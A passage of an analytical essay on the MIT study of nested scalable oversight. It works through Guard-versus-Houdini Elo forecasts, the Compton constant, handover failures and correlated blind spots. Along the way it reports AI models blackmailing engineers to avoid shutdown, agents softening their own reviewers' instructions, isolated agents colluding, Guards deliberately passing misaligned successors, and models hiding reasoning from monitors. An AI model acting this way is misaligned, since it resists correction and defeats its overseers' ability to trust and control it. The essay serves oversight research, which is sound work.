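The most striking gains in the numerical search depend on the same assumption. Engels and colleagues find that, in some regions of their plots, a chain raises the Guard's chance of success from about 5 percent to about 95 percent (log odds of −3 to 3). With slopes of 1, this requires a Guard advantage of roughly 1,100 points. A Guard with that advantage would lose to an equally capable Houdini only about once in 500 games.

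Chains do help when the game stays the same and the Guard advantage is large. In a single step, the odds of failure rise tenfold for every 400 points of general gap if the slopes are 1. In a well-designed chain, the chance of failure grows roughly in proportion to the gap while that chance is small. With a Guard advantage of 1,000 points, widening the gap from 1,000 to 2,000 cuts the success rate from 50 to 0.3 percent for a single step, but only from 95.2 to 90.6 percent for the best chain.

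### The advantage needed for one failure in 100,000

The formula can also be solved for how far a game would have to favour the Guard to meet a chosen standard. This example uses a general gap of 400 points, slopes of 1, and a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ for one complete run of the chain, a rate that Engels and colleagues took from aviation.

With a single step, the Guard needs a lead of 2,000 Elo points over the Houdini to fail only once in 100,000 attempts. The Houdini's extra capability is worth 400 points, so the Guard's advantage at equal capability must be 2,400. With two steps, each may fail only once in 200,000 attempts, which raises the required lead to 2,120. But each Houdini is now only 200 points ahead of its Guard, so the required advantage at equal capability falls to 2,320. Three steps require 2,324, so two steps require the smallest advantage.

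A chain therefore reduces the 2,400-point requirement by only 80 points. Flatter curves would not help much either, because a Guard would still need 2,000 points against Houdinis that gained nothing from general capability. Most of the requirement comes from how strict the target is.

Splitting a gap into steps reduces the required advantage more when the gap is wider. For a gap of 1,000 points, a single step would require an advantage of 3,000 points, while six steps would require about 2,480. If the standard were the looser 10⁻⁴ figure from nuclear safety, a two-step chain across 400 points would require an advantage of about 1,920.

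For comparison, a Guard that wins 90 percent of its games against equally capable Houdinis has an advantage of 382 points. A Guard with an advantage of 2,320 points would lose about once in 630,000 games, which is far too rare to measure in an experiment the size of Wargames.

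## Predicted success rates at a 400-point gap

Engels and colleagues put the fitted lines for each game into the chain formula and searched for the number of steps that maximized the chance of success. They predict that when the target Houdini is 400 general Elo points above the starting Guard, oversight succeeds 51.7 percent of the time in Debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent in Wargames. An earlier version of the paper gave 51.4 percent for Debate and 9.8 percent for Wargames, so the decimals mean little.

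The forecasts assume that every Guard and Houdini stays on the rising part of its line, where ratings have not leveled off, even though 400 points is wider than any gap in the experiments. The forecasts also depend on the starting Guard's general Elo, which the paper does not state.

### Separating the gap from the game

A Guard can have a 10 percent chance because the Houdini is far more capable, or because the game was already hard for it against an equal. The Elo formula can separate the two. In a single step, a 400-point gap multiplies the Houdini's odds by 10 to the power of its slope, m_H. Reversing that gives the Guard's odds against an equally capable Houdini:

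odds at equal capability = odds at a 400-point gap × 10^(m_H)

Engels and colleagues do not publish the slopes, so the table shows the success rate at equal capability that each forecast implies under four possible slopes.

| Game | Forecast at 400 points | Equal capability, m_H = 0 | m_H = 0.5 | m_H = 1 | m_H = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 51.7% | 77% | 91% | 97% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | 13.5% | 33% | 61% | 83% |
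| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | 10.0% | 26% | 53% | 78% |
| Wargames | 9.4% | 9.4% | 25% | 51% | 77% |

These values equal the single-step success rates if one step is best at a 400-point gap. If a chain of steps does better, the single-step rates are lower than these values.

In Wargames, the Houdini line is flat or shallow, so the low forecast comes mostly from the game rather than the capability gap. The win rates, which ran from about 20 to 80 percent, a range of 482 Elo points, give a rough limit on the slope. If the extremes came from the weakest Guard facing the strongest Houdini and the reverse, each player's general Elo changed by 274 points between those two matchups, and the two slopes add up to about 1.8. Houdinis gained less than Guards, so their slope was below 0.9, and the starting Guard would win at most about 45 percent of its games against an equal. With a Houdini slope of 0.3,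 it would win only 17 percent. The 400-point gap would then lower its chances from 17 to 9.4 percent, a much smaller drop than its initial shortfall from 50 percent.

Backdoor Code has almost the same forecast, 10 percent, but for nearly the opposite reason. Among the models tested, Guards outperformed equally capable Houdinis. If the starting Guard also has that advantage, the forecast requires a Houdini slope above 0.95, and the capability gap accounts for most of the failures.

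The difference matters to a developer deciding what to improve. Suppose the Houdini slope is 1 in Backdoor Code and 0.3 in Wargames. Using a weaker Houdini to halve the gap to 200 points would raise the single-step success rate from 10 to 26 percent in Backdoor Code, but only from 9.4 to 13 percent in Wargames. In Wargames, a more capable Guard would help more than a smaller gap. If the Guard slope there is 1.4, making the Guard 400 points more capable would raise the success rate to 57 percent, even if the Houdini also gained 400 points and the gap stayed the same.

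Mafia lies between the two. Houdinis improve with general capability, so part of the Guard's disadvantage comes from the gap. But the starting Guard would be favored against a Houdini of equal general capability only if the Houdini slope is above about 0.8.

### A puzzle about the starting Guard

The measured win rates give a rough check on which Guard the forecasts start from. In Wargames, the lowest win rate was about 20 percent. If Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest Guard, won at that rate against the strongest Houdini, widening the gap from 274 to 400 points would reduce its win rate to about 17 percent with a Houdini slope of 0.3. A 9.4 percent win rate would require a starting Guard roughly 100 points weaker than any model in the study.

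In Backdoor Code, a forecast of 10 percent at 400 points, starting from Llama 3.2 3B, would need a Houdini slope of about 3. That is too steep for the game's results. Even the weakest Guards won about half their games against the strongest Houdinis, and the full range of win rates suggests that the Guard and Houdini slopes add up to only about 1.4. A stronger starting Guard would lower the Backdoor Code forecast, because Houdinis gain faster than Guards in that game, but it would raise the Wargames forecast.

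One possible explanation is that the fitted Houdini curve in Backdoor Code was flat among weak models and then rose steeply, in which case the forecast would have used only the steep part. The win rates are also approximate, and a single extreme pairing may lie some distance from the fitted lines. Still, it is hard to find one starting Guard that fits both games. Engels and colleagues could settle this by publishing the slopes and the starting rating with each forecast.

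### Scores that need no skill

Debate's 51.7 percent is the highest of the four rates, but it is only slightly above the 50 percent a judge would get by tossing a coin. If the judge works out the correct answer in some debates and guesses in the rest, it needs to work out only 3.4 percent of them to score 51.7 percent. On that reading, a judge 400 points behind the debaters contributes almost nothing.

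The other games have different baselines, so the four forecasts can't form a ranking.

| Game | Forecast | What a Guard with no skill could score |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 50%, by choosing at random |
| Mafia | 13.5% | About 47%, by voting at random |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | 100%, by flagging every program |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Not measured |

The Mafia forecast is lower than the success rate of about 20 percent in the worst pairings tested, where discussion may already have misled the villagers.

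A Guard in Backdoor Code also wins whenever the Houdini fails to produce a working entry, so the Guard's success rate can fall to 10 percent only if the Houdini produces working entries for at least 90 percent of the problems. The best Houdini in the study did so for a little over half. A model 400 points above the starting Guard might reach 90 percent, but this is an untested assumption in the forecast.

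Researchers could find the baseline for Wargames by replaying the game with a monitor that does nothing, or one that repeats the same five routine precautions every month. If the routine monitor won more than 9.4 percent of its games against strong Houdinis, the forecast would underestimate even a very simple overseer.

### How the forecasts change with the gap

The predicted success rate generally falls as the gap widens. Engels and colleagues write in their post that it quickly falls to zero after a gap of around 1,000 points. Debate is an exception in the paper, with a curve that settles near 50 percent because the judge tosses a coin.

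Random guessing can explain this only indirectly, because the Elo formula has no floor at 50 percent. The curve levels off because the debaters' line is flat, and the level depends on the starting judge. Guessing keeps weak judges near 50 percent in the data, so a forecast that starts from one of them would stay near 50 percent at any gap. With the same flat line, the forecast for a judge that was right 80 percent of the time would stay at 80 percent.

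Engels and colleagues also report that the best number of steps rises with the gap in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, because Guards gain faster than Houdinis in those games. For Debate and Wargames, this conflicts with their result that one step is always best when the Houdini line is completely flat. The conflict is sharper in an earlier version of the paper for any game with a slightly falling Houdini line, because that version replaced negative slopes with zero, which makes the line completely flat.

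Both statements can be true if the lines rise very slightly. If the Houdini slope in Debate is 0.05, the Guard slope is 1 and the forecast at 400 points is 51.7 percent, a second step becomes worthwhile at a gap of about 950 points. At 1,000 points, it raises the success rate from 47.4 to 48.0 percent, a gain too small to matter. In Wargames, with slopes of 1.4 and 0.3, a second step starts to help at about 760 points. At 800 points, it raises the success rate from 4.9 to 5.3 percent.

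If the best number of steps does rise in Wargames, the forecast must have used a rising Houdini line. That fits the April post better than the October paper, because Houdinis improve slowly in the post, while their ratings are mostly constant in the paper.

The Wargames forecast at 400 points also seems likely to describe a single Guard facing the target directly. One step is best whenever the domain gap exceeds the general gap multiplied by the average slope. A forecast of 9.4 percent implies a domain gap of at least 394 points, so the average slope would have to be above 0.98 for adding steps to help. Based on the win rates, it appears to be about 0.9. The published figure may therefore be very weak evidence about nested scalable oversight, the plan it was meant to assess.

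Backdoor Code is different because Houdinis gain faster than Guards. Engels and colleagues find a "Goldilocks zone" of gaps where two steps are best, while one step is better at smaller and larger gaps. They chart the zone but do not give its limits in the text. The table uses an invented game to show how such a zone arises. In this game, the starting Guard has a 500-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, the Guard slope is 0.5 and the Houdini slope is 1.5.

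| General gap | Success with one step | Success with two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76.0% | 71.3% |
| 400 | 36.0% | 38.0% |
| 600 | 9.1% | 11.0% |
| 800 | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.32% | 0.25% |

Two steps work best at gaps between about 335 and 870 points. At smaller gaps, the direct contest is easy enough that a second one only adds risk. At larger gaps, the halfway model has lost most of the Guard advantage, because Houdinis improve faster than Guards as capability rises. At a gap of 1,000 points, the halfway model is exactly even with an equally capable Houdini and is no use as an intermediate overseer. Even between 335 and 870 points, the second step never adds more than about three percentage points, so the choice between one and two steps would make little difference to a developer.

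### The Compton constant and the control half-life

Engels and colleagues hope that better versions of these games will eventually make it possible to estimate the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent AI. They call this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. According to a story they describe as apocryphal, Compton and colleagues estimated a chance of less than 3 × 10⁻⁵ (about one in 33,000) that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and Compton therefore supported the 1945 Trinity test. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua gives the odds as slightly under one in 3 million, about 90 times lower.

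The paper proposes using the framework's win probability to estimate the Compton constant, the probability of losing control. That win probability is the Guard's chance of winning, so the Compton constant should be one minus it. A 9.4 percent chance of successful oversight corresponds to a 90.6 percent chance of losing control.

The constant covers one episode of oversight. If episodes happen at regular intervals of length τ, each fails with probability p, and any failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control after time t is

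P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

Setting this to one half gives the control half-life:

t½ = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

An earlier version of the paper had a minus sign in the exponent of the first formula, which would make control more likely over time, and omitted the logarithm in the denominator of the second, which would give a negative half-life.

| Chance of failure per episode | Half-life in episodes | Half-life with one episode a day |
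|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3 | Less than a day |
| 48.3% (Debate forecast) | 1.05 | About a day |
| 1% | 69 | 69 days |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 19 years |
| 0.001% | 69,314 | 190 years |

With a half-life of 0.3 episodes, control would probably end at the first episode, which only 10 percent of cases would survive. If episodes are daily, even a failure rate of one in 100,000 gives a half-life of only 190 years. A 1 percent failure rate gives a half-life of 69 years if there is one episode a year. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often episodes occur as well as how often they fail, and suggest that good policy could make episodes much rarer.

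An episode is harder to define for AI than for a reactor or a flight. It might be the release of a new model, a day's work by a deployed one, or a single program sent for review. The same company could have a long half-life or a very short one depending on the definition, so a failure rate from a game is of little use until someone specifies which real event the game represents.

The formula also treats p as known and constant. Suppose there is an even chance that an overseer never fails and an even chance that it fails in 2 percent of episodes. Its average failure rate is 1 percent, for which the formula gives a 50 percent chance of keeping control through 69 episodes. The actual chance is 62 percent, and it never falls below 50 percent over any number of episodes. Getting through the early episodes without a failure would be evidence that the overseer is the kind that never fails. If each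 new generation of AI is harder to oversee, p rises over time and the formula overstates the half-life.

### Tegmark's 90 percent

In May 2025, newspapers and technology sites reported a much more dramatic number, a 90 percent chance that advanced AI will pose an existential threat. According to dev.ua, which drew on The Guardian, the estimate came from Max Tegmark, one of the paper's four researchers. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* attributes it to calculations similar to Compton's. Tegmark wanted the companies building superintelligence to calculate the Compton constant themselves, saying it was "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'".

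At a 400-point gap, the paper's predicted failure rates are 86.5 percent for Mafia, 90.0 percent for Backdoor Code and 90.6 percent for Wargames. The similarity to Tegmark's 90 percent estimate of the Compton constant, which does not appear in the paper, suggests that he based it on these rates. Applying results from these games to the fate of humanity requires several further premises.

The predicted failure rates would measure existential risk from the first superintelligent AI only if several conditions held. The AI would have to be about 400 points ahead of its overseer, and the fitted lines would have to continue that far. Supervising it would have to resemble one of the three harder games, with rules no more favourable to the Guard. The AI would also have to want to escape. The games give no evidence of how often an AI would try, because their Houdinis were following instructions. Finally,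 one defeat would have to cause a permanent loss of control that threatened humanity's existence.

Uncertainty about these premises can change the answer substantially. If there were a 50 percent chance that the AI tried to escape, a 90 percent chance that oversight then failed, and a 50 percent chance that nobody could reverse the failure, the overall risk would be 22.5 percent. Repeated attempts or a wider gap would raise it. A 22.5 percent risk would still be alarming, but the drop from 90 percent comes from the two 50 percent figures, which are illustrative assumptions and were not measured in the games.

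The paper's claims are more cautious than the headlines were. Engels and colleagues call their games relatively simple and say the most important next step is to try the method in more realistic settings, such as training from human feedback or AI control experiments, where developers test safeguards against a model that may be working against them. They write that the result would serve as an estimate of the chance that powerful AI escapes human control only after that step. In an earlier version, they left open whether scalable oversight will work in the real world, because that depends on the slopes and starting advantages of the methods developers plan to use.

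## Whether an overseen model can become the next overseer

The chain formula multiplies the Guards' chances of winning and treats each beaten Houdini as a trustworthy Guard for the next step. In their post, Engels and colleagues describe each trusted AI as aligning the next. But a Guard can beat a model in a game without aligning it, and no experiment in the study ran two steps in a row. Engels and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that real oversight may involve "dependencies between steps that could compound or attenuate errors".

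For a handover to succeed, the Guard has to win its game, the model it oversaw has to be aligned afterwards (pursuing the goals its developers intend), and that model then has to oversee its successor honestly and as well as it can. The games measure only how often the Guard wins.

### What a win tells a developer

Losing to the Guard doesn't change the Houdini in either Backdoor Code or Wargames. In Backdoor Code, a Guard can win by flagging a program that the Houdini has deliberately spoiled. The developer then knows the model sabotages code, which is a reason not to promote it to overseer. In Wargames, a Guard win means the AI did not escape within five simulated months, though it may still be trying.

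In the study, changing a model's instructions was enough to switch it between the Houdini and Guard roles. The Guard ratings therefore describe models that were willing to act as Guards. If a model misbehaved because of its training, new instructions might not be enough to make it a faithful overseer.

A developer would have to do something between the two games, probably retrain the model, and that can fail too. If each handover works with probability h, a chain of n steps has n − 1 handovers and succeeds with probability

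p(n) × h^(n−1)

where p(n) is the original forecast. This assumes that one bad handover ruins the chain. The table applies it to the earlier example in which the general gap and the Guard advantage are both 1,000 points.

| Steps | Every handover works | 99% work | 95% work | 90% work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 89.6% | 88.7% | 85.2% | 80.7% |
| 4 | 94.8% | 92.0% | 81.3% | 69.1% |
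| 6 | 95.2% | 90.5% | 73.7% | 56.2% |

The best number of steps is six if handovers never fail and two if 5 percent of them fail. In the earlier example, a second step raised the chance of success only from 15.1 to 18.4 percent, so adding that step helps only if the handover works more than 82 percent of the time.

### Whether alignment training carries over

Retraining a model on the behaviour its Guard caught may remove little beyond that behaviour. Anthropic found in 2025 that models from several companies would blackmail engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a research digest, training against similar scenarios suppresses the measured behaviour without reducing misalignment in audits that use other situations. In a chain, such a model would pass its Guard's test and become the next Guard while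 still misaligned.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has a similar concern. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an early negative result that also suggests poor generalisation. Models trained on documents about aligned AI before final tuning scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests as models trained on documents about misaligned AI.

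There is also evidence that fixes can carry over to larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had trained. They beat methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and were correcting a much weaker model, small enough to train in about half an hour on one graphics processor, whereas an oversight chain needs weaker models to correct stronger ones. The study also had public benchmarks that could show whether each fix had worked.

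A model with no hidden agenda may still be a lenient overseer. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs that launched their own reviewers and sometimes gave them instructions that made the reviews much less critical. The tentative explanation is a learned habit of playing down problems, which does not require a hidden agenda. The MIT games would not reveal this habit, because the researchers wrote the Guards' instructions.

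It is also getting harder to check whether a Guard is really trying. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A developer who reads a Guard's notes may therefore learn less about how it reached its verdict. For this reason, Lindsey's team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

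### Two steps at 70 percent

Even if handovers work perfectly and each of two steps succeeds 70 percent of the time, the chance that both succeed depends on how their outcomes are correlated.

| Relation between the steps | Chance that the second succeeds if the first did | Chance that both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Failures never coincide | 57% | 40% |
| Independent | 70% | 49% |
| Both succeed or both fail | 100% | 70% |

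The 40 percent figure is the lowest possible, reached when the two failures never occur in the same run. In that case, 30 percent of runs fail at the first step and another 30 percent at the second, leaving 40 percent with no failure.

Correlation between the steps therefore helps a chain, even though people usually worry about correlated failures. A chain fails whether one step goes wrong or both do, so for given failure rates, fewer runs fail when both steps go wrong in the same runs.

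In practice, success at one step could raise or lower the chance of success at the next. A method that works at one step may also work at the next, which would raise the second step's chance of success above 70 percent. But a model trained against its Guard's verdicts may have learned what that Guard misses. It could then miss the same things when it becomes a Guard, which would lower the second step's chance of success.

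If every step in a chain is very reliable, assuming that the steps are independent gives close to the lowest possible chance of success. The six-step chain in the first table succeeds 95.2 percent of the time if its steps are independent and every handover works. If the steps are not independent, the figure could be anywhere from 95.1 to 99.2 percent. Six steps at 70 percent each would succeed 12 percent of the time if independent, but anywhere from 0 to 70 percent otherwise. For a developer with reliable steps, independence therefore matters less than whether the handovers work and whether the estimated reliability of each step is right.

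### Mistakes that models share

A Guard is likely to miss a flaw if it has the same blind spot as the model that produced it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Raw agreement is misleading, because two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will be right together or wrong together on 82 percent of questions by chance. Their measure removes this effect:

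similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of zero means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers, so that models copied from one another would not distort the result. Mistakes were more similar among more accurate models.

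They also had nine models judge written answers from 39 models, without giving the judges an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because models that resembled the judges also tended to be more accurate, but with accuracy held constant the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model 67 percent, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

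Similarity was also a drawback in training. When a strong model learned from a weaker model's answers, it improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85 across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, but only −0.35 after controlling for the difference in the two models' accuracy.

These results point to a possible drawback of narrow steps that the Elo formula leaves out. Splitting a gap into many steps pits models of similar capability against each other, and if one company builds the whole chain, they probably share training data too. A Guard might then do worse against its neighbour than its rating predicts. Engels and colleagues could check whether Guards in their existing results underperform against Houdinis from the same company. The evidence from Goel and colleagues is only correlational, and answering exam questions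 is very different from detecting deception.

### Several Guards and several pieces of evidence

A developer could assign several Guards to each step, but correlated failures make extra Guards less useful, because they help only if they catch flaws the others miss. If three Guards each miss 30 percent of flaws independently, all three miss the same flaw only 2.7 percent of the time. Suppose instead that 20 percent of flaws are undetectable by any available model, and that each Guard independently misses one in eight of the rest. Each Guard still misses 30 percent overall, but all three miss the same flaw 20.2 percent of the time, and a hundred Guards would still miss 20 percent of flaws.

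The five villagers in Mafia and the five verdicts in Backdoor Code work in a similar way, but each set comes from a single model, so its members are likely to share blind spots. Using different methods of oversight may not help enough either. *Returning to ARC* argues that such methods will break down once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when an adviser points it out, and that the point at which this happens seems highly correlated across methods.

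The same problem affects the evidence that a new model is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a plan much like nested scalable oversight (NSO). Agent N helps estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is good enough, Agent N+1 joins the workforce that assesses Agent N+2.

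They imagine that Agent N writes ten papers, each suggesting that Agent N+1 is not scheming, but that all ten share an assumption about how such agents work. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of scheming was 50 percent beforehand and each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers would reduce the chance to 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the assumption is false, in which case the papers would have reached the same results whether or not the agent was scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9 percent, even if nobody made a mistake in any individual paper.

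This argument doesn't require Agent N to be dishonest. Bowkis and colleagues expect that training on human approval will leave mainly the errors that human reviewers are least likely to notice. They add that if Agent N+1 will do alignment research itself, a safety assessment has to cover both scheming and whether anyone will be able to assess that research well enough to judge Agent N+2. The chain formula has no term for whether the research can be assessed that well.

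### False alarms and second attempts

The formula also includes no penalty for false alarms. Suppose that 20 percent of new models are misaligned, and that a Guard flags 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the aligned ones. Two thirds of its alarms are correct. If only 2 percent of new models are misaligned, just 14 percent of the same Guard's alarms are correct, and a company under pressure to release a model might start to ignore them. Even if every model in a six-step chain were aligned, there would be a 47 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

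After an alarm, a developer would probably retrain the model and test it again. Suppose the Guard catches a misaligned model 80 percent of the time, each retraining has a 50 percent chance of fixing it, and the developer repeats this until the model passes. Ignoring false alarms, one third of the models that started out misaligned would pass while still misaligned, compared with one fifth in a single test. If the first retraining also taught unfixed models to hide better, so that the Guard caught only half of them from then on, the share would rise to 47 percent. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping a separate test they never use to guide training.

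Repeating a failed handover can also rescue a chain, but only if someone notices the failure. In the six-step example with handovers that work 95 percent of the time, if the developer notices half of the failed handovers before they do harm and repeats them, the chain's chance of success rises from 74 to 84 percent.

### When the Guard helps the Houdini

A misaligned Guard might let its successor through on purpose. The Guard's report would look the same as a report on a sound model, so the developer would have no warning and no reason to try again. Keeping the two models apart may not prevent this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate.

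Elo ratings can't account for collusion because they come from games in which each side was told to win. A developer could test for collusion by adding work with known flaws to a Guard's queue and counting how much of it the Guard reports. The test would work only if the Guard couldn't tell the planted work from its successor's. A second Guard from another company would have less in common with the successor, but results from Goel and colleagues suggest it would still share some blind spots.

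### People as the first overseer

The chain starts with a person, and people have no rating on this scale. Only models answer on Chatbot Arena, and no humans played as Guards in the MIT study. The first step depends only on how often people beat the first model at the game, so it doesn't require a general Elo for people. Researchers could measure that win rate directly by having people play as Guards.

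The experiments in *Confirmation bias* suggest that people would be weaker Guards than one might hope. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, then again after questioning an OpenAI model they knew was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent. The model alone scored 75 percent, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

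People did worst when the model was wrong, which is when they were most needed. The model's answer was wrong in 192 cases, one for each participant, and people reached the right answer in only 72 of them, or 38 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both answers did better when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. In a second experiment, people became more confident in a system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

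*Confirmation bias* also offers a less hopeful reading of Bowman and colleagues' results, in which human–AI pairs outperformed both people and the model working alone. People in that study probably did well partly because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

The participants in the first experiment were not specialists and spent about seven minutes on each question. Experts with more time would probably catch more errors. But the model was an early chatbot whose errors were unintentional, and a capable model that was trying to deceive people might be much harder to catch.

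### Why the simple formula is still useful

Multiplying the steps' chances of success gives the whole chain's chance of success, even if the steps are dependent, as long as each chance is conditional on all the earlier steps succeeding. Engels and colleagues assume that the ratings give these conditional probabilities. Anyone who doubts this can replace a number or add a factor, as with the handovers above, and see whether the conclusion changes. The simple formula provides the baseline for such comparisons. In the handover example, adding a 5 percent handover risk cuts the best chain from six steps to two.

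Researchers could already measure some of the missing numbers. Engels and colleagues say they could not train their Houdinis to misbehave across the full range of models, because many are proprietary. But eight of the 14 are open models that anyone can download and retrain, with general Elo ratings from 1103 to 1255, which is enough for a short chain. Researchers could train a mid-ranked model to misbehave, retrain it using a weaker Guard's verdicts, and then make it the Guard against a stronger model. If it won less often than an unmodified copy of itself, the difference would be a first measurement of how much performance is lost in a handover.

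## How far the fitted curves can be extended

The 14 models in the MIT study span 274 points of general Elo, from 1103 to 1377, so the forecasts for a gap of 400 extrapolate beyond the gaps that Engels and colleagues tested. Data are also sparse for the wider gaps within the tested range. Only 8 of the 196 possible pairings put the Houdini more than 200 points ahead of the Guard, and in all eight the Houdini is one of the three strongest models.

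How far a forecast reaches beyond the data depends on the target's rating as well as the gap. If the Guard is the weakest model in the study, a target 400 points ahead has a general Elo of 1503, which is 126 points above the strongest model tested. At the same gap, a Guard rated 1300 would face a target rated 1700, which is 323 points above the strongest model. With a gap of 1,000, even the weakest Guard would face a target rated 2103, and the Houdini line would extend 726 points past the data, more than two and a half times the width of the range it was fitted to.

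### Where the leading models stand now

Most of the games date from February to April 2025. On Arena's list of 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 1502. These scores can't be used directly in the 2025 curves because the scale has changed.

Two of the study's models show how much the Arena scale has shrunk since 2025. Llama 3 70B, rated 1207 in the study, now ranks between models rated 1280 and 1274. Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated 1356 in the study, now ranks between models rated 1382 and 1342. The gap between Llama and Gemini was 149 points in 2025 and is now between 62 and 108. A slope of 1 on the old scale would therefore be between about 1.4 and 2.4 on the current one. If the whole scale had shrunk in the same proportion, Gemini 4 Carbon's current rating of 1527 would correspond to a 2025 rating between 1560 and 1800.

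On the current scale, Gemini 4 Carbon is 145 to 185 points ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, so voters would prefer its answer about 70 to 74 percent of the time. The top 15 entries are within 34 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 is one point behind the older Claude Opus 4.6, so chat votes may no longer separate the strongest models well. If those models still differ a lot in their ability to deceive or detect, their game ratings would rise steeply with little change in general Elo, and a line fitted to weaker models would not predict the rise.

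### What a small error in a slope does

A forecast multiplies the Houdini slope by the gap, so an error in the slope matters more at wider gaps. If the true slope is higher than the fitted one by δ, the Guard's real odds in a single step are the predicted odds divided by 10^(δ × gap/400). The table shows an invented game in which the starting Guard has a 200-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini and the Guard slope is 1.

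| Houdini slope | One step, gap of 400 | One step, gap of 1,000 | Best chain, gap of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 33% | 3.1% | 12.9% |
| 1.0 | 24% | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| 1.2 | 17% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

At an Elo gap of 400, the predicted success rate is twice as high with the shallowest slope as with the steepest. At a gap of 1,000, it is ten times as high for a single step and more than twenty times as high for the best chain. The chain is more sensitive because an error in the slope shifts every step's predicted probability in the same direction, and these errors compound when the probabilities are multiplied.

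With 14 models, an error of 0.2 in the slope would not be surprising. If the Houdini ratings scatter around the line by 50 points, as in the earlier Wargames example, the slope has a standard error of 0.17. The height of the line also becomes less certain farther from the middle of the data.

| General Elo of the Houdini | Where this is | Standard error of the line, in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 1227 | Average of the tested models | 13 |
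| 1377 | Strongest tested model | 29 |
| 1503 | 400 above the weakest Guard | 49 |
| 2103 | 1,000 above the weakest Guard | 151 |

With that much scatter, a 95 percent confidence interval around a forecast of 10 percent at a gap of 400 would run from about 6 to 17 percent. The interval around a forecast of 1 percent at a gap of 1,000 would run from 0.15 to 6 percent. Both intervals are too narrow, because they don't account for errors in the Guard line or for the possibility that the Houdini line bends.

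### What could bend the lines

The forecasts leave out plateaus, so they could be too high or too low if one role's ratings levelled off. Suppose both slopes are 1, the Guard has a 200-point advantage at equal capability, and developers always keep the Guard 200 points behind the model it oversees. If neither role plateaus, the Guard wins half its games in every generation. If Guard performance stops improving above a general Elo of 1400, a Guard with a general Elo of 1600 wins only 24 percent of its games. If Houdini performance plateaus at 1400 instead, the same Guard wins 91 percent. Models rated up to 1377 would give identical data in both cases because they fall below the plateau.

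Training the adversaries could also change the fitted line, because the study's Houdinis were following a prompt and had no practice at the game. If training added 200 points to every Houdini, the line would rise but keep its slope, and a Guard with even odds would see its chance of winning fall to 24 percent. But stronger models may learn more from the same training. If it added 100 points to the weakest tested model and 300 to the strongest, the slope would rise by 0.73. A Guard at the bottom of the range that had even odds against a Houdini 400 points ahead would then win about 9 percent of the time. Developers can train Guards as well, so it is hard to guess which side would gain overall.

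New abilities are another reason for caution. None of the 14 models belongs to the generation trained to reason at length before answering. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published on 2 December 2026, reports that several properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving AI are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

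*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news article by 凤凰网科技, gives some of the institute's figures. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

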